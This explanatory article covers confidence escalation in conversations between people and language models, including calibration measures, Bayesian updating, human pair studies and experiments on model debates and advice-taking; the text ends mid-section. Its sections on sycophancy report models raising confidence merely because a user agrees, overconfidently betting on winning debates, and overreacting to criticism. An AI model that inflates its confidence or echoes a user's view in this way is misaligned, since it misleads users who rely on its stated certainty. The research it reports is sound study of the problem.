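# Confidence escalation in conversations between people and AI models

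## What confidence, calibration and escalation mean in a conversation

Confidence escalation is a rise in confidence over the course of a conversation without a matching rise in accuracy. In a conversation between a person and a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, it can occur in how certain the person is or in how much certainty the model's text expresses. Each side responds to the other, and the escalation is mutual when each side's rising confidence further raises the other's.

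Suppose a driver hears a hum from the front of her car and is about 60% confident that a wheel bearing has worn out. She suggests this to a chatbot, which replies that a worn bearing could well be the cause. Encouraged, she writes that it must be the bearing, and the chatbot replies that the symptoms point strongly to it. Two exchanges later, she is ordering the part and the chatbot no longer says "could", although nobody has jacked up the car to check. An exchange is one user message plus the model's reply, and each message is a turn.

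The first reply may deserve a little weight, since a model's training text includes a good deal about cars. The later replies rest on the same description of the hum. She may still be right about the bearing, but she became more certain without becoming more likely to be right.

### How to obtain a confidence

Confidence here means the probability that a person or model assigns to a claim or answer being right. The usual way to measure a person's confidence is to ask. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) put 200 multiple-choice questions to 15 models and one volunteer, who had a minute for each, and collected an answer and a confidence rating from 0 to 100 for every question.

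A model can likewise state its confidence as a number, or it can use words. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) had models choose among seven phrases from "very low" to "very high". They spaced the phrases evenly between 0 and 1, so "somewhat high" counted as 0.67. Chatbot users mostly see confidence expressed in everyday hedges like "probably", which have no agreed values.

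A researcher can also estimate a model's confidence from the probabilities it computes as it writes. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the probabilities of an answer's tokens can be combined into a score, usually by averaging so that long answers are not penalized for their length. A variant, P(True), shows the model its answer, asks whether it is true, and uses the probability of "true" as the score. Another method is to ask the same question many times, perhaps 20, and use the share of replies that agree with the answer being tested. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared stated numbers, P(True) and agreement among repeated samples over the course of a dialogue in *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions*.

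Different methods of measuring confidence give different results, and even a single method may give different results for the same answer. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, held the answers of five open models fixed and read the token probabilities after different prompts. The average score was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answers. This makes confidence hard to study in conversations, where the preceding text changes at every turn. When Zhang and colleagues added a filler question and answer, containing no information, to a city-guessing game, the P(True) score of one model, Qwen2.5-72B, rose from 52% to 67%. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues presented the same answer once as the model's own reply and once as the user's suggestion. Confidence averaged 16 to 27 points higher, depending on the method, when the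 answer was presented as the model's own.

A study that reports rising confidence has to say which signal rose. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, point out that users see only the text, so the signals that can mislead them are stated numbers and hedges. Token probabilities are more useful for analysing the model.

### Calibration and its measures

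A confidence of 80% is well calibrated if the answers given with it are right 80% of the time.

In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to pick open conjectures in geometric analysis that it had at least an even chance of settling, and to give a probability for each. After an audit, 87 clear and still-open problems remained. The model solved nine of them, which is a remarkable mathematical result, but its success rate of about 10% was far below the 50% or more that its selections implied.

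| Stated probability | Problems | Average stated | Solved | Solutions the stated figures imply | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 2 | 22.1 | 20.1 |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 1 | 11.8 | 10.8 |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 3 | 12.3 | 9.3 |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 3 | 6.6 | 3.6 |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| All | 87 | 61.7% | 9 | 53.7 | 44.7 |

The expected calibration error (ECE) summarises such a table. It takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each band, ignores the sign, and averages the gaps with each band weighted by its size:

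ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |confidence_b − accuracy_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in band b and N is the total number of answers. Multiplying a band's gap by its number of problems gives its excess solutions, so the ECE is 44.7 divided by 87, or 0.513. *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes calculating the same sum separately for each turn of a conversation.

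The Brier score is calculated without grouping forecasts into confidence bands. It is the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. The mathematics forecasts scored 0.351, which is worse than the 0.25 that saying 50% every time would have scored.

Neither ECE nor the Brier score is enough alone. A forecaster who put 10.3% on each of the 87 problems would have an ECE of zero but give no hint about which to attempt. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense raise this objection to ECE, and add that its value shifts with the choice of bands. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they actually hold, but it mixes calibration with the ability to tell easy cases from hard ones. In *ConfidenceBench*, the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro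 Preview, got 82.7% of the questions right and the volunteer got 70.5%, yet their Brier scores were almost the same, at 0.103 and 0.105. A third measure, AUROC, measures only ranking. It is the probability that a right answer carries more confidence than a wrong one, with 0.5 as chance. The mathematics forecasts had an AUROC of 0.714, so they were a decent guide to which problems to try first, even though they were very poorly calibrated.

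Recent models differ in how overconfident they are. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.6-sol stated about 98% confidence but was right about 82% of the time, whereas Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated when the evidence was clean and mildly overconfident when it was buried. Inflated confidence can still be informative. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports expected calibration errors of 0.16 to 0.27 for the verbal confidence of four models, which fell to 0.005 to 0.032 after rescaling with a correction fitted on other questions.

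### When a rise is warranted

Confidence ought to rise when evidence comes in, so a rising line is not by itself a symptom of anything.

The driver who is 60% confident that her bearing has worn now runs a roadside test that is right 75% of the time, whether or not the bearing has worn. Of 100 drivers in her position, 60 have a worn bearing. The test comes out positive for 45 of those and, wrongly, for 10 of the other 40. A positive result should raise her confidence to 45 out of 55, or 81.8%, and a negative one should lower it to 15 out of 45, or 33.3%. This calculation uses Bayes' rule, the standard account of how a rational agent revises a probability.

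The test comes back positive 55% of the time and negative 45%, so her belief in the worn bearing after the test averages 0.55 × 81.8% + 0.45 × 33.3% = 60%, the same as before the test. The average has to stay the same, because if she expected the test to raise her belief on average, she should already have raised it. Statisticians call this the martingale property.

Her confidence in whichever diagnosis she currently favours, by contrast, rises on average. Before the test, she is 60% confident that the bearing is at fault. After a positive result she is 81.8% confident that it is, and after a negative one she is 66.7% confident that the cause is something else. Across the 100 drivers, the average after the test is 75%. Accuracy also rises to 75%, because 45 of the drivers now correctly blame the bearing and 30 correctly rule it out.

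*Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2021) shows that both facts hold for rational agents generally. Such an agent must on average grow more certain as she learns, and her beliefs must move for that to happen. If movement is the sum of squared changes in belief, and uncertainty is p(1 − p), then expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty. In the driver's test example, both equal 0.058. An agent who regularly ends up very sure with hardly any movement is not updating rationally.

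A model's growing confidence in its answer over ten turns does not by itself show escalation. A test for escalation must either track confidence in one fixed claim, even if the speaker comes to favour a different answer, or compare confidence in the current answer with accuracy.

For fixed claims, *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) regresses each change in belief on the belief before it. A rational agent's slope is zero. A positive slope means that high beliefs tend to go higher and low ones lower, which He and colleagues call entrenchment. They found positive slopes in 51 of 54 set-ups in which models from 2024 and 2025 reasoned step by step. Another model rated the belief expressed in the text at each step. The method needs no answer key, so it is useful for the many conversations that have none. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*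 (2026) applies this test and Augenblick and Rabin's test to AI agents.

The martingale property constrains only the average change in a belief, so a rational belief can still usually move in one direction. *Rational predictions often update predictably* (Lewis, 2023) gives the example of questions about whether something will happen by a certain date, where a good forecast often moves gradually in one direction as days pass without the event. A belief of 90% that rises to 95% on 18 occasions out of 19, and falls to zero on the other, is rational. Anyone who sampled a single run would probably see only the rise. Augenblick and Rabin likewise note that no statistical test can show that a single stream of very small movements is irrational. A single chat log in which confidence inches upward is therefore weak evidence of escalation.

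Comparing confidence with accuracy also takes many cases. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, argue that whether an update is warranted depends on the support available at the time, because good evidence sometimes points to a wrong answer. That seems right. A driver with a false positive made no mistake in moving to 81.8% confidence. Accuracy still matters because luck averages out over many drivers, so their overall accuracy shows how strong the support was.

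### Log-odds, and three places where escalation can arise

Independent pieces of evidence add up on the log-odds scale, log(p/(1 − p)). A belief of 60% is 0.405 in natural logarithms. A test that is right three times as often as it is wrong adds or subtracts log 3, or 1.099. The positive result brings the total to 1.504, which is 81.8% again. Near the top of the percentage range, a small rise can take a lot of evidence. Going from 99% to 99.9% takes as much as going from 50% to 91%. At 100% the log-odds are infinite. Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, warns that models' stated probabilities tend to cluster at the extremes, and once a model has stated 100%, its answers can't show any further rise in confidence.

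Suppose the driver now counts her one test twice, perhaps because she reports the result to the chatbot and treats its agreement as a second test. This adds or subtracts another 1.099 in log-odds, which puts her belief in the worn bearing at 93.1% or 14.3%. Her confidence in the favoured diagnosis now averages about 90%, while her accuracy is still 75%, so her confidence has escalated by 15 points. Her average belief in the worn bearing only slips from 60% to 57.6%, because the excess certainty runs in both directions and nearly cancels. A regression of the change in belief on the starting belief does show the escalation. During the second count, a belief of 81.8% rises and one of 33.3% falls, which gives a slope of about 0.63. Anyone tracking belief in a fixed claim therefore has to compare changes with starting beliefs, as well as average over conversations.

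Such overcounting can happen in the model, in the user, or in the loop between them.

The main suspected cause of escalation on the model's side is sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or validate the user regardless of the truth. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) traces the popular definition to Sharma and colleagues, who described responses that match the user's beliefs over truthful ones. In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) give the example of a model that assigns a claim a probability of 0.7, then raises it to 0.95 after learning only that the user believes it. That is an increase of 2.1 in log-odds, which would be justified if the user were a source that is right about 89% of the time. For a claim about a car, a veteran mechanic's belief might justify that increase, but a driver's hunch would not.

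A model is sometimes right to agree with a user. Shapira and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 adopted a user's suggested answer 21% of the time, while Claude Sonnet 5 did so 78% of the time. When the suggestion came from a source described as trustworthy, the figures were 27% and 98%. For half the questions, the model's first answer was wrong and the suggestion was correct, so Opus's low rates partly reflect a failure to accept corrections rather than good judgment.

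A user's confidence can escalate even when the model's does not, if the user takes a fluent reply as a second opinion. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that people adjust their trust to how confident a model appears, but a badly calibrated model's tone is a poor guide to whether it is right.

A feedback loop of rising confidence is hard to see from either side of the conversation. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes a user who shares a belief, receives examples that the chatbot chose to fit it, and treats them as independent evidence. The user grows more certain with each example but learns nothing about the world. They apply Bayes' rule correctly and are mistaken only about where the examples come from. For escalation to be mutual, the user's increased certainty must also make the model's next reply more confident. If the two then settle on a joint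 answer, their shared confidence in it (team confidence) can reflect the overconfidence of both. A chat log in which both become more confident does not establish that they influenced each other, since each could have done so for separate reasons.

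## How confidence changes when two people talk

Heath and Gonzalez (1995), in *Interaction with others increases decision confidence*, reported three studies in which people discussed a question with others before making a final decision alone. In the studies that used sports predictions, discussion made people more confident, but their predictions were no more accurate and their confidence was no better calibrated. Confidence also rose when people discussed dilemmas about whether to take a risk, which have no right answer.

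Heath and Gonzalez gave two reasons to doubt the natural explanation, that people become more confident because they collect information when they talk. First, information should make people more accurate as well as more confident, but the sports predictors did not become more accurate. Second, people who hear information against their view should switch sides or at least become less sure, but few did in the risk dilemmas. Even people whose discussion partners all disagreed with them often did neither.

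Heath and Gonzalez proposed instead that people construct a rationale when they have to explain a choice in conversation, and that the rationale makes the choice feel safer. In their third study, people working alone built a case for their position, and their confidence still rose. Heath and Gonzalez call this a preliminary test. It suggests that explaining is enough to raise confidence, but it doesn't show that explaining accounts for the whole rise in a real conversation.

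People sometimes do adjust their confidence in response to a partner. In *The Perceptual and Social Components of Metacognition*, Pescetelli, Rees and Bahrami (2016) had 16 pairs judge faint visual patterns. Each person bet up to £1 on an answer, saw the partner's bet, and then agreed on a joint bet. Agreement raised the bets and disagreement lowered them, though by unequal amounts. People may find it harder to dismiss a partner's bet against their answer than an argument against it.

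### Which pairs gain confidence, and whether they earn it

In *Confidence in Dyadic Decision Making* (2015), 686 people took a true/false trivia test so hard that they did no better than chance. Then 72 of them worked in pairs on a matched test. Pairs of two unconfident people gained the most confidence, mixed pairs gained some, and pairs of two confident people gained none. All three kinds of pair got about 55% of the answers right, so the unconfident pairs became more confident without becoming much more accurate.

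Later work contradicts the ranking. Blanchard, Aidman and colleagues (2026), in *How trait confidence and communication shape dyadic decision outcomes and confidence matching*, report that pairs of confident people gained the most, both in their previous study and in a new one with 105 pairs. They suspect that the 2015 study measured people's usual confidence poorly because it relied on a single trivia test. Starting confidence also matters, since people who start near 100% have little room to rise. Two people's personalities are not yet a safe basis for predicting how far their confidence will rise.

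The new study is also a useful counterexample to the idea that talk only inflates confidence. Students answered general knowledge questions with two options, first alone and then a second time. The second answer came after no contact, after five seconds of looking at the partner's answer and confidence, or after a spoken discussion that had to end in a joint answer. Averaged over the three kinds of pair, the results were:

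| Before the second answer | Accuracy, first to second | Confidence, first to second |
|---|---|---|
| No contact | 75.1% to 75.3% | 70.4% to 69.6% |
| Saw partner's answer | 75.4% to 81.7% | 70.3% to 74.0% |
| Discussed it | 73.8% to 82.9% | 66.0% to 68.6% |

Accuracy rose by more than confidence in both social conditions, so this was not escalation. If anything, the students ended up underconfident. Each accuracy score was based on only ten questions, so the scores were not very reliable. Still, the contrast with the trivia study makes sense, because the students' confidence was a fair guide to who was right and so gave their partners useful information.

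The table also doesn't fit well with rationale construction. If explaining a choice were the main thing that raised confidence, discussion should have raised it more than seeing a number did. Blanchard and colleagues expected this result based on *Learning to Make Collective Decisions* (Mahmoodi, Bang and colleagues, 2013). However, the comparison is imperfect because the discussion condition used different questions, on which people started out less confident.

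Unearned confidence can also lead people to neglect useful advice after the conversation ends. Julia Minson and Jennifer Mueller asked 252 people to estimate nine quantities, on topics such as US geography and commerce, either alone or in pairs. They then showed everyone other people's estimates and let them revise their own. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Two Heads Are Not Always Better Than One*, the pairs were more confident and took less of this outside advice. The pairs' estimates were slightly more accurate at first, but no longer were after the revisions.

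Some of the pairs' reluctance to use outside estimates was reasonable. If everyone's estimates are equally good and their errors are independent, a person working alone should give one outsider's estimate a weight of one half, but a pair should give it only one third, because its own estimate already combines two opinions. But the pairs were too reluctant. Minson and Mueller found that the pairs would have been significantly more accurate if they had yielded to the outside estimates.

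### Confidence matching

Partners' average stated confidence also tends to converge, which psychologists call confidence matching. Matching differs from escalation because a person with a hesitant partner may express less confidence. The pair's average rises only if the less confident partner moves further, and Blanchard and colleagues cite evidence that this typically happens.

The standard demonstration that partners' confidence converges is a 2017 experiment by Bang and colleagues. As Blanchard and colleagues describe it, two people made a visual judgment separately, and each then saw the other's answer and confidence. The computer took the more confident answer as the pair's joint decision, a rule that Koriat had also studied. Over many trials, partners' confidence ratings became more alike than those of people working alone, especially when the partners got feedback. Matching confidence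 gave the best joint accuracy when partners had similar ability and helped less when their abilities differed.

Suppose Ana and Ben are equally good at judging a picture. Each gets a clear view half the time and is then right 90% of the time. With a poor view, each is right 60% of the time, so alone each is right 75% of the time overall. Now suppose both say "sure" after a clear view and "unsure" after a poor one, and they go with the more confident answer, tossing a coin to settle ties. The pair then relies on a clear view whenever either of them has one, and is right 82.5% of the time. But if Ben is so timid that his "sure" sounds weaker than Ana's "unsure", her answer always wins and the pair is right only 75% of the time. If they matched how they express confidence, the pair would again be right 82.5% of the time.

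Suppose Ben is now worse at the task, so that he is right 70% of the time after a clear view and 55% after a poor one. If he still says "sure" as often as Ana does, the pair can't tell from their words that his "sure" is less reliable than hers, and they are right 74.4% of the time, slightly less often than Ana alone. If both stated calibrated percentages instead, the same rule would make them right 77.5% of the time, because Ben would prevail only when he had a clear view and Ana had a poor one.

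*Does interaction matter* reports another experiment with a visual task that supports this. Putting both partners' confidence on a common scale made the more confident answer more likely to be right when the partners were about equally reliable, but less likely when they weren't. Unequal partners did better by talking than by following whoever was more confident, apparently because they considered how trustworthy each other's confidence was.

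### Whether private confidence moves too

A person who says "90%" to keep up with a confident partner may still privately feel 75% sure. In *Normative and Informational Confidence Matching*, Friedemann, Bang and Yeung tried to separate informational matching, in which a partner's confidence changes how sure a person is, from normative matching, in which the person changes only the confidence they report, for instance to keep an equal say.

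In two experiments, with 29 and 59 people, participants judged which of two boxes held more dots or which of two displays was redder. Each participant worked with two simulated partners they believed were real people. Both partners were right about 80% of the time, but one stated about 67% confidence on average and the other about 92%. In the informational condition, participants got no feedback and earned more for accurate confidence ratings, so a partner's confidence was one of the few clues to how hard the task was. In the normative condition, they got feedback on every trial and the more confident answer became the joint decision, which gave them a reason to match their partner's confidence.

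Participants stated higher confidence with the confident partner, by 4.5 and 5.7 points in the two sessions of the informational condition and by 7.4 and 7.5 points in those of the normative condition. These shifts are large, given that participants were only about 5 points more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones. Their accuracy did not depend on the partner.

To gauge private confidence, Friedemann and colleagues sometimes offered participants a second, easier look before they committed to an answer. Someone who is privately sure has little reason to accept. In the normative condition, people with the confident partner accepted more often than others who had stated the same confidence, which suggests that they were less sure than they claimed. In the informational condition, people who stated the same confidence accepted equally often with either partner, as expected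 if their private confidence had also changed.

The evidence that private confidence changes is the weaker part of this result. In the informational condition, people declined the second look more often with the confident partner, but the difference was not statistically significant in either experiment. The key contrast between the two conditions was significant only in the first experiment.

*Interpersonal alignment of neural evidence accumulation to social exchange of confidence* reports two studies, of 12 and 15 people, with simulated partners whom the participants again took to be human. A confident partner made people faster and more confident but no more accurate. Their pupils were also smaller between trials than with an unconfident partner, which is a sign of lower private uncertainty, though pupils also respond to effort and arousal. These participants got feedback, and the more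 confident answer settled their joint decisions, much as in the normative condition of Friedemann and colleagues, yet there private confidence seemed not to change. A confident partner can clearly raise the confidence people express without making them more accurate, but it is still uncertain when it also changes what they believe.

### Counting one's own opinion as new evidence

When one person repeats what another has said, a single piece of evidence can pass for two. *Naïve information aggregation in human social learning* (Fränken, Valentin and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of two colleagues who recommend a coffee shop, when only one has been there and the other is repeating what the first one said. In the paper's experiments, people had to work out whether they were on a planet where two thirds of the fish were blue or one where two thirds were red. Each participant caught an occasional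 fish and saw the running judgments of two others on the same planet. Some participants knew that one of these two could see the other's judgments, so two matching opinions might come from a single catch. Most people's answers still fitted a model in which people take every judgment at face value.

In a two-way conversation, the opinion a person hears repeated can be their own. Pescetelli (2017), in *On the Use of Metacognitive Signals to Navigate the Social World*, illustrates this with a simulation. Suppose Ana favours "left" with strength 0.6 and Ben favours "right" with strength 0.4, written as −0.4. Each adds 80% of the other's view to their own starting view. After one exchange, Ana is at 0.28 and Ben is at 0.08, so he now narrowly favours "left".

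They should stop there, since neither has seen anything new. Ben switched to "left" only because of Ana. But suppose she treats his new view as fresh evidence and adds 80% of it to her original 0.6. She is now at 0.66, more confident than when she started, even though all she has learned from Ben's own observation is that he disagreed.

If they keep going, they settle where each view equals the starting view plus a share w of the partner's current one. With a₀ and b₀ as the starting views, Ana ends at:

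a = (a₀ + w·b₀) / (1 − w²)

The numerator is Ana's view after a single exchange, and the denominator accounts for the echo. Ben adopts a share w of Ana's view and she takes back a share w of that, so w² of her own opinion returns to her on every round trip. At w = 0.8, the echo multiplies the result of a single exchange by about 2.8, and Ana ends at 0.78. If these values are read as log-odds, her confidence starts at 65% and should fall to 57%, but the echo raises it to 69%. If Ben had agreed with her at strength 0.4, a single exchange would have raised her confidence to about 72%, and the echo would have raised it to 93%.

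Pescetelli, working with Nick Yeung at Oxford, tested for the echo in 24 pairs, nearly all of them friends of the same gender. The partners sat on either side of a wooden screen and saw two boxes of dots for 160 milliseconds. Each bet up to 50 tokens on which box had more dots, then had five seconds to revise the bet while seeing the partner's. In one condition, the display showed only the partner's first bet. In the other, it showed the partner's cursor live, which let each person watch the other react but added no information about the dots.

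When partners agreed at first, their confidence rose more with the live display than when the first bet stayed fixed on the screen, and when they disagreed it fell less. With the live display, the more one partner's confidence changed after agreement, the more the other's did, which did not happen with the fixed bet. People became markedly more confident after a disagreement on 2.0% of trials with the live display and 1.5% without it. The extra cases came from the more confident partner, as the simulation predicts. In two follow-up experiments, reminders of the starting bets did not remove the main effects, so people were not simply forgetting where they had begun.

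The echo was small. Confidence rose more with the live display than without it, partly because it started slightly lower, and final confidence was almost the same, at 34.9 tokens with the live display and 34.7 without. Average accuracy rose from 72% to 75% after the exchange, with no difference between the displays. People usually moved their cursor once and then left it near the new position, so their opinions had little time to feed back on each other.

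In Pescetelli's experiment, people with the fixed display gained less confidence from agreement than Bayes' rule would predict from the stated bets, because they discounted their partners' opinions. With the live display, they gained about the right amount, because counting an opinion twice roughly offset the discounting. After disagreement, people stayed too confident with either display.

### When one partner is a model

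Ana and Ben each saw the dots for themselves. Pescetelli suggests that this independence protected their accuracy, and that partners with a shared bias might have led each other into more errors. The chatbot in the wheel-bearing example has only the driver's description of her car, so more of its reply can simply repeat her opinion.

The weights may also differ. People in Pescetelli's experiment often ignored their partners, so the echo was weak. A sycophantic model may give the user's view far more weight. If the two sides give each other different weights, w² in the formula becomes the product of the user's weight and the model's. If a user gives the model's replies half weight and the model adopts the user's view in full, the user would end up with twice the log-odds that a single exchange supports. If the product reached 1, confidence would never settle. The formula leaves out much of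 what happens in real conversations, but it shows that a low weight on one side can offset a high weight on the other.

People's motives for matching a partner's confidence may not apply to conversations with chatbots either. Friedemann and colleagues used simulated partners that had fixed levels of confidence and passed for human. A chatbot's replies change with what the user writes, and the user usually knows that it is a machine. People do move towards an AI's stated confidence, but they have less reason to do so out of politeness or to secure an equal say.

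People in these conversations often get no feedback on whether they are right, which affects whom they trust. In other experiments, Pescetelli gave participants simulated advisers. Those who got no feedback tended to trust an adviser who shared their own bias, while those who got feedback tended to trust one with the opposite bias, whose advice was more informative. The same preference may lead people to trust an agreeable chatbot as long as nobody checks whether its answers are correct.

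Rationale construction doesn't require a partner. A driver who types out a careful argument that the bearing is worn may become more confident in that diagnosis before the chatbot replies.

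## How a language model's confidence changes during a conversation

A language model's confidence can rise or fall when another party disagrees with it. Models that argue an assigned side in a debate become more confident that they will win. But a model that is shown another model's different answer can lose far more confidence than the disagreement warrants. The change depends largely on whether the model can see its earlier answer and whether its instructions allow it to change sides.

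The most direct measurements of confidence were made on models from 2024 and early 2025, while tests published in late 2026 mostly count how often a model changes its answer.

### Debates in which both sides expect to win

For *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) staged 60 policy debates among ten models available in early 2025. In each debate, two models argued opposite sides of a motion over three rounds. After every round, each model bet between 0 and 100 on its own victory. The bets were hidden from the opponent, so a model could not gain by bluffing.

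The bets averaged 72.9% at the start of the debates and 83.3% at the end. In 61.7% of the debates, both sides put their own chances of winning at 75% or more.

Only one side can win a debate, so the two sides' chances of winning add up to 100% and average 50%, however good the debaters are. Two final bets of 83.3% add up to about 167%, which is 67 points too high. The pair's average Brier score is 0.361 whichever side wins, worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by each betting 50%.

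The calculation doesn't need a judge's verdict, which is useful because language models often judge such debates, and studies cited in *CRAwDAD* (Vamosi and Forkert, 2026) suggest that they tend to favour the last speaker. The 10.4-point rise in confidence is escalation and can't be explained by greater accuracy, because debaters as a group win half the time however long they debate.

A single pair of bets that adds up to more than 100% would be much weaker evidence of overconfidence than a pattern across many debates. Two poker players with good hands can each reasonably expect to win, because neither sees the other's cards. Over many hands, though, the players' estimates must average 50% if they are well calibrated. Debaters have less reason than poker players to both expect to win, since by the last round they have read nearly all the same speeches.

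Unequal ability can't explain the result either. A strong model may be right to bet 80% against a weak one, but then the weak one should bet 20%. Prasad and Nguyen also had models debate identical copies of themselves, and in one version told the models the odds were exactly even.

| Opponent | Average opening bet | Average final bet | Final excess over 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A different model | 72.9% | 83.3% | 33.3 points |
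| An identical copy | 64.1% | 75.2% | 25.2 points |
| An identical copy, with even odds stated | 50.0% | 57.1% | 7.1 points |

Telling the models the odds removed their overconfidence at the start, but their confidence still rose during the debate. On the log-odds scale, it rose a little over half as much as in the other debates between copies. The models may have opened with a bet of 50.0% only because they were repeating the number in their instructions. The later bets are harder to dismiss, because the models had been given the right answer and still moved away from it.

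### What the bets leave open

The debaters did not choose their sides, and a model told to argue for a motion may treat a confident bet as part of the role. Keeping the bets private removes the motive to intimidate the opponent, but the model could still bet confidently to stay in role.

Each round also adds another speech for the model's own side to the text it reads before betting. Heath and Gonzalez found that people who build a case for their position become more confident even when working alone, and something similar may happen here. The debates provide no way to distinguish this effect from role-playing.

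A bet on winning also differs from confidence in a claim. A debater can be 85% sure of winning while rating the motion it defends as probably false. The rising bets therefore don't show that the models came to believe in the policies they were defending, and they aren't a reason to expect a chatbot's confidence about a car repair to rise by the same 10 points.

In an assigned debate, the opponent argues the other side whatever the facts are, so a debater is right not to treat the disagreement itself as evidence about the motion. A driver who tells a chatbot that the bearing can't be the cause, by contrast, might know something about the car. But a debate opponent's speeches are evidence about who will win, and on average the debaters became less realistic about their chances after reading them. No one had flattered the debaters or agreed with them, so this kind of escalation doesn't require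 sycophancy.

### When disagreement lowers confidence too far

*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) studied models that were free to change their answers. The team, from Google DeepMind, Google Research and University College London, asked the models to choose between two latitudes for a city, such as 16.8 or 25.3 degrees for Ban Pa Sak. Their main model was Gemma 3 12B, a small open model that Google released in 2025.

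After the model answered, the researchers gave it a second prompt with advice from a fictional adviser. The prompt described the adviser as another model with an accuracy between 50% and 100%. The researchers made the advice agree or disagree with the model's first answer, or left it blank. They also either showed the model its first answer or replaced that answer with "xx". This produced 36 versions of the second prompt, and they tested Gemma on each of 2,000 questions in every version.

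Kumaran and colleagues measured confidence from the token probabilities of the two options and rescaled it to improve calibration. They tracked confidence in the model's first answer throughout, even when the model switched to the other option. Each adviser had a stated accuracy, so the researchers could also use Bayes' rule to calculate how confident the model should be after receiving the advice.

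Suppose the model is 80% confident and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees. Bayes' rule gives:

(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 63.2%

The model should lose about 17 points and keep its answer. If the same adviser agrees, confidence should rise to 90.3%.

When Gemma could not see its first answer, its confidence moved on average 2.58 times as far as Bayes' rule prescribes if the adviser disagreed, but only 1.095 times as far if the adviser agreed. In the example, those averages would lower confidence to about 37% after disagreement, which is enough to change the answer, and raise it to about 91% after agreement.

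Gemma gave even poor advisers too much weight. An adviser who is right 50% of the time on a question with two options is no better than a coin flip, so its advice shouldn't change the model's confidence. Yet Gemma switched answers more often than not when its initial confidence was below about 77%. With an adviser who was right 60% of the time, the threshold was 92%. A Bayesian who started at 92% would still be 88% confident after the adviser disagreed, and would keep the answer.

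Some of this switching was noise, because the model answered from scratch each time and its replies vary between runs. It changed about one answer in eight even without advice. When an adviser opposed its answer, it switched 85% of the time.

### The effect of seeing its own answer

When Gemma was shown its earlier answer, it changed that answer in 39% of the cases where the adviser disagreed, compared with 85% when it wasn't shown the answer. When it was shown its earlier answer but given no advice, it never changed the answer, and its confidence rose well above the ideal level even though it had received no new information.

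The next table gives the average difference between Gemma's final confidence in its first answer and the confidence that Bayes' rule prescribes.

| Advice | First answer hidden | First answer visible |
|---|---|---|
| None | +0.1 points | +21.0 points |
| Agrees | +5.1 points | +9.0 points |
| Disagrees | −30.0 points | +8.6 points |

In an ordinary chat, the model can see its earlier replies, so the right-hand column is closer to everyday use. When someone disagrees in that setting, the opposing advice still has about twice the effect it should. But the visible earlier answer raises the model's confidence, and the model ends up moderately overconfident.

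Kumaran and colleagues tested several explanations for why a model tends to keep an answer it can see. To test whether the model was just copying, they asked it which of two numbers was even and sometimes replaced its correct first answer with the wrong one. The model usually changed the planted answer, so it was still using the question. To test whether text in the conversation outweighs knowledge from training, they asked about invented cities and gave all the latitudes in the prompt. The effect was just as strong, which counts against that explanation.

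Attributing the visible answer to a different model of similar size removed the effect. Gemma then changed its initial answer 33% of the time, compared with 31% when no answer was visible. Another model's answer should carry more weight than Gemma's own, because it is a second opinion, while Gemma's earlier answer tells it nothing that it could not work out again. The result is consistent with the finding of Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues that models are more confident in an answer presented as their own.

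It may also help explain the debates. A debater reads its own speeches before each bet, and its instructions, unlike Gemma's, don't allow it to switch positions. This is a guess, since neither experiment used the other's set-up.

Sycophancy explains only part of Gemma's behaviour. A model that just went along with others should have overreacted to agreement as well as to disagreement. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that training on human feedback may make models too deferential to criticism, but they did not compare models with and without that training. They also did not find that agreement raises confidence much, but when the first answer was visible, confidence was already mostly above 90%, which left little room for agreement to raise it.

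Gemma 3 27B and GPT-4o also overreacted to opposing advice. OpenAI's o1-preview also kept its answers when they were visible, but its token probabilities were not available, so its confidence is unknown. A small DeepSeek model did not follow the advice at all. Kumaran and colleagues published the work in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026, but the models date from 2024 and early 2025. The task was also limited to choosing between short answers, with no discussion.

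### How sure the user sounds

Users seldom come with an accuracy figure, as the fictional adviser did, but they do indicate how sure they are. *Accounting for Sycophancy in Language Model Uncertainty Estimation* (Sicilia, Inan and Alikhani, NAACL 2025) simulated users who suggested an answer. Some added that they were about 20% sure, some about 80% sure, and the rest gave no figure.

Sicilia and colleagues tested five open models from 2023 and 2024 on 3,900 reasoning and factual-knowledge questions and 800 forecasts of how unfinished conversations would turn out, such as whether two negotiators would reach a deal.

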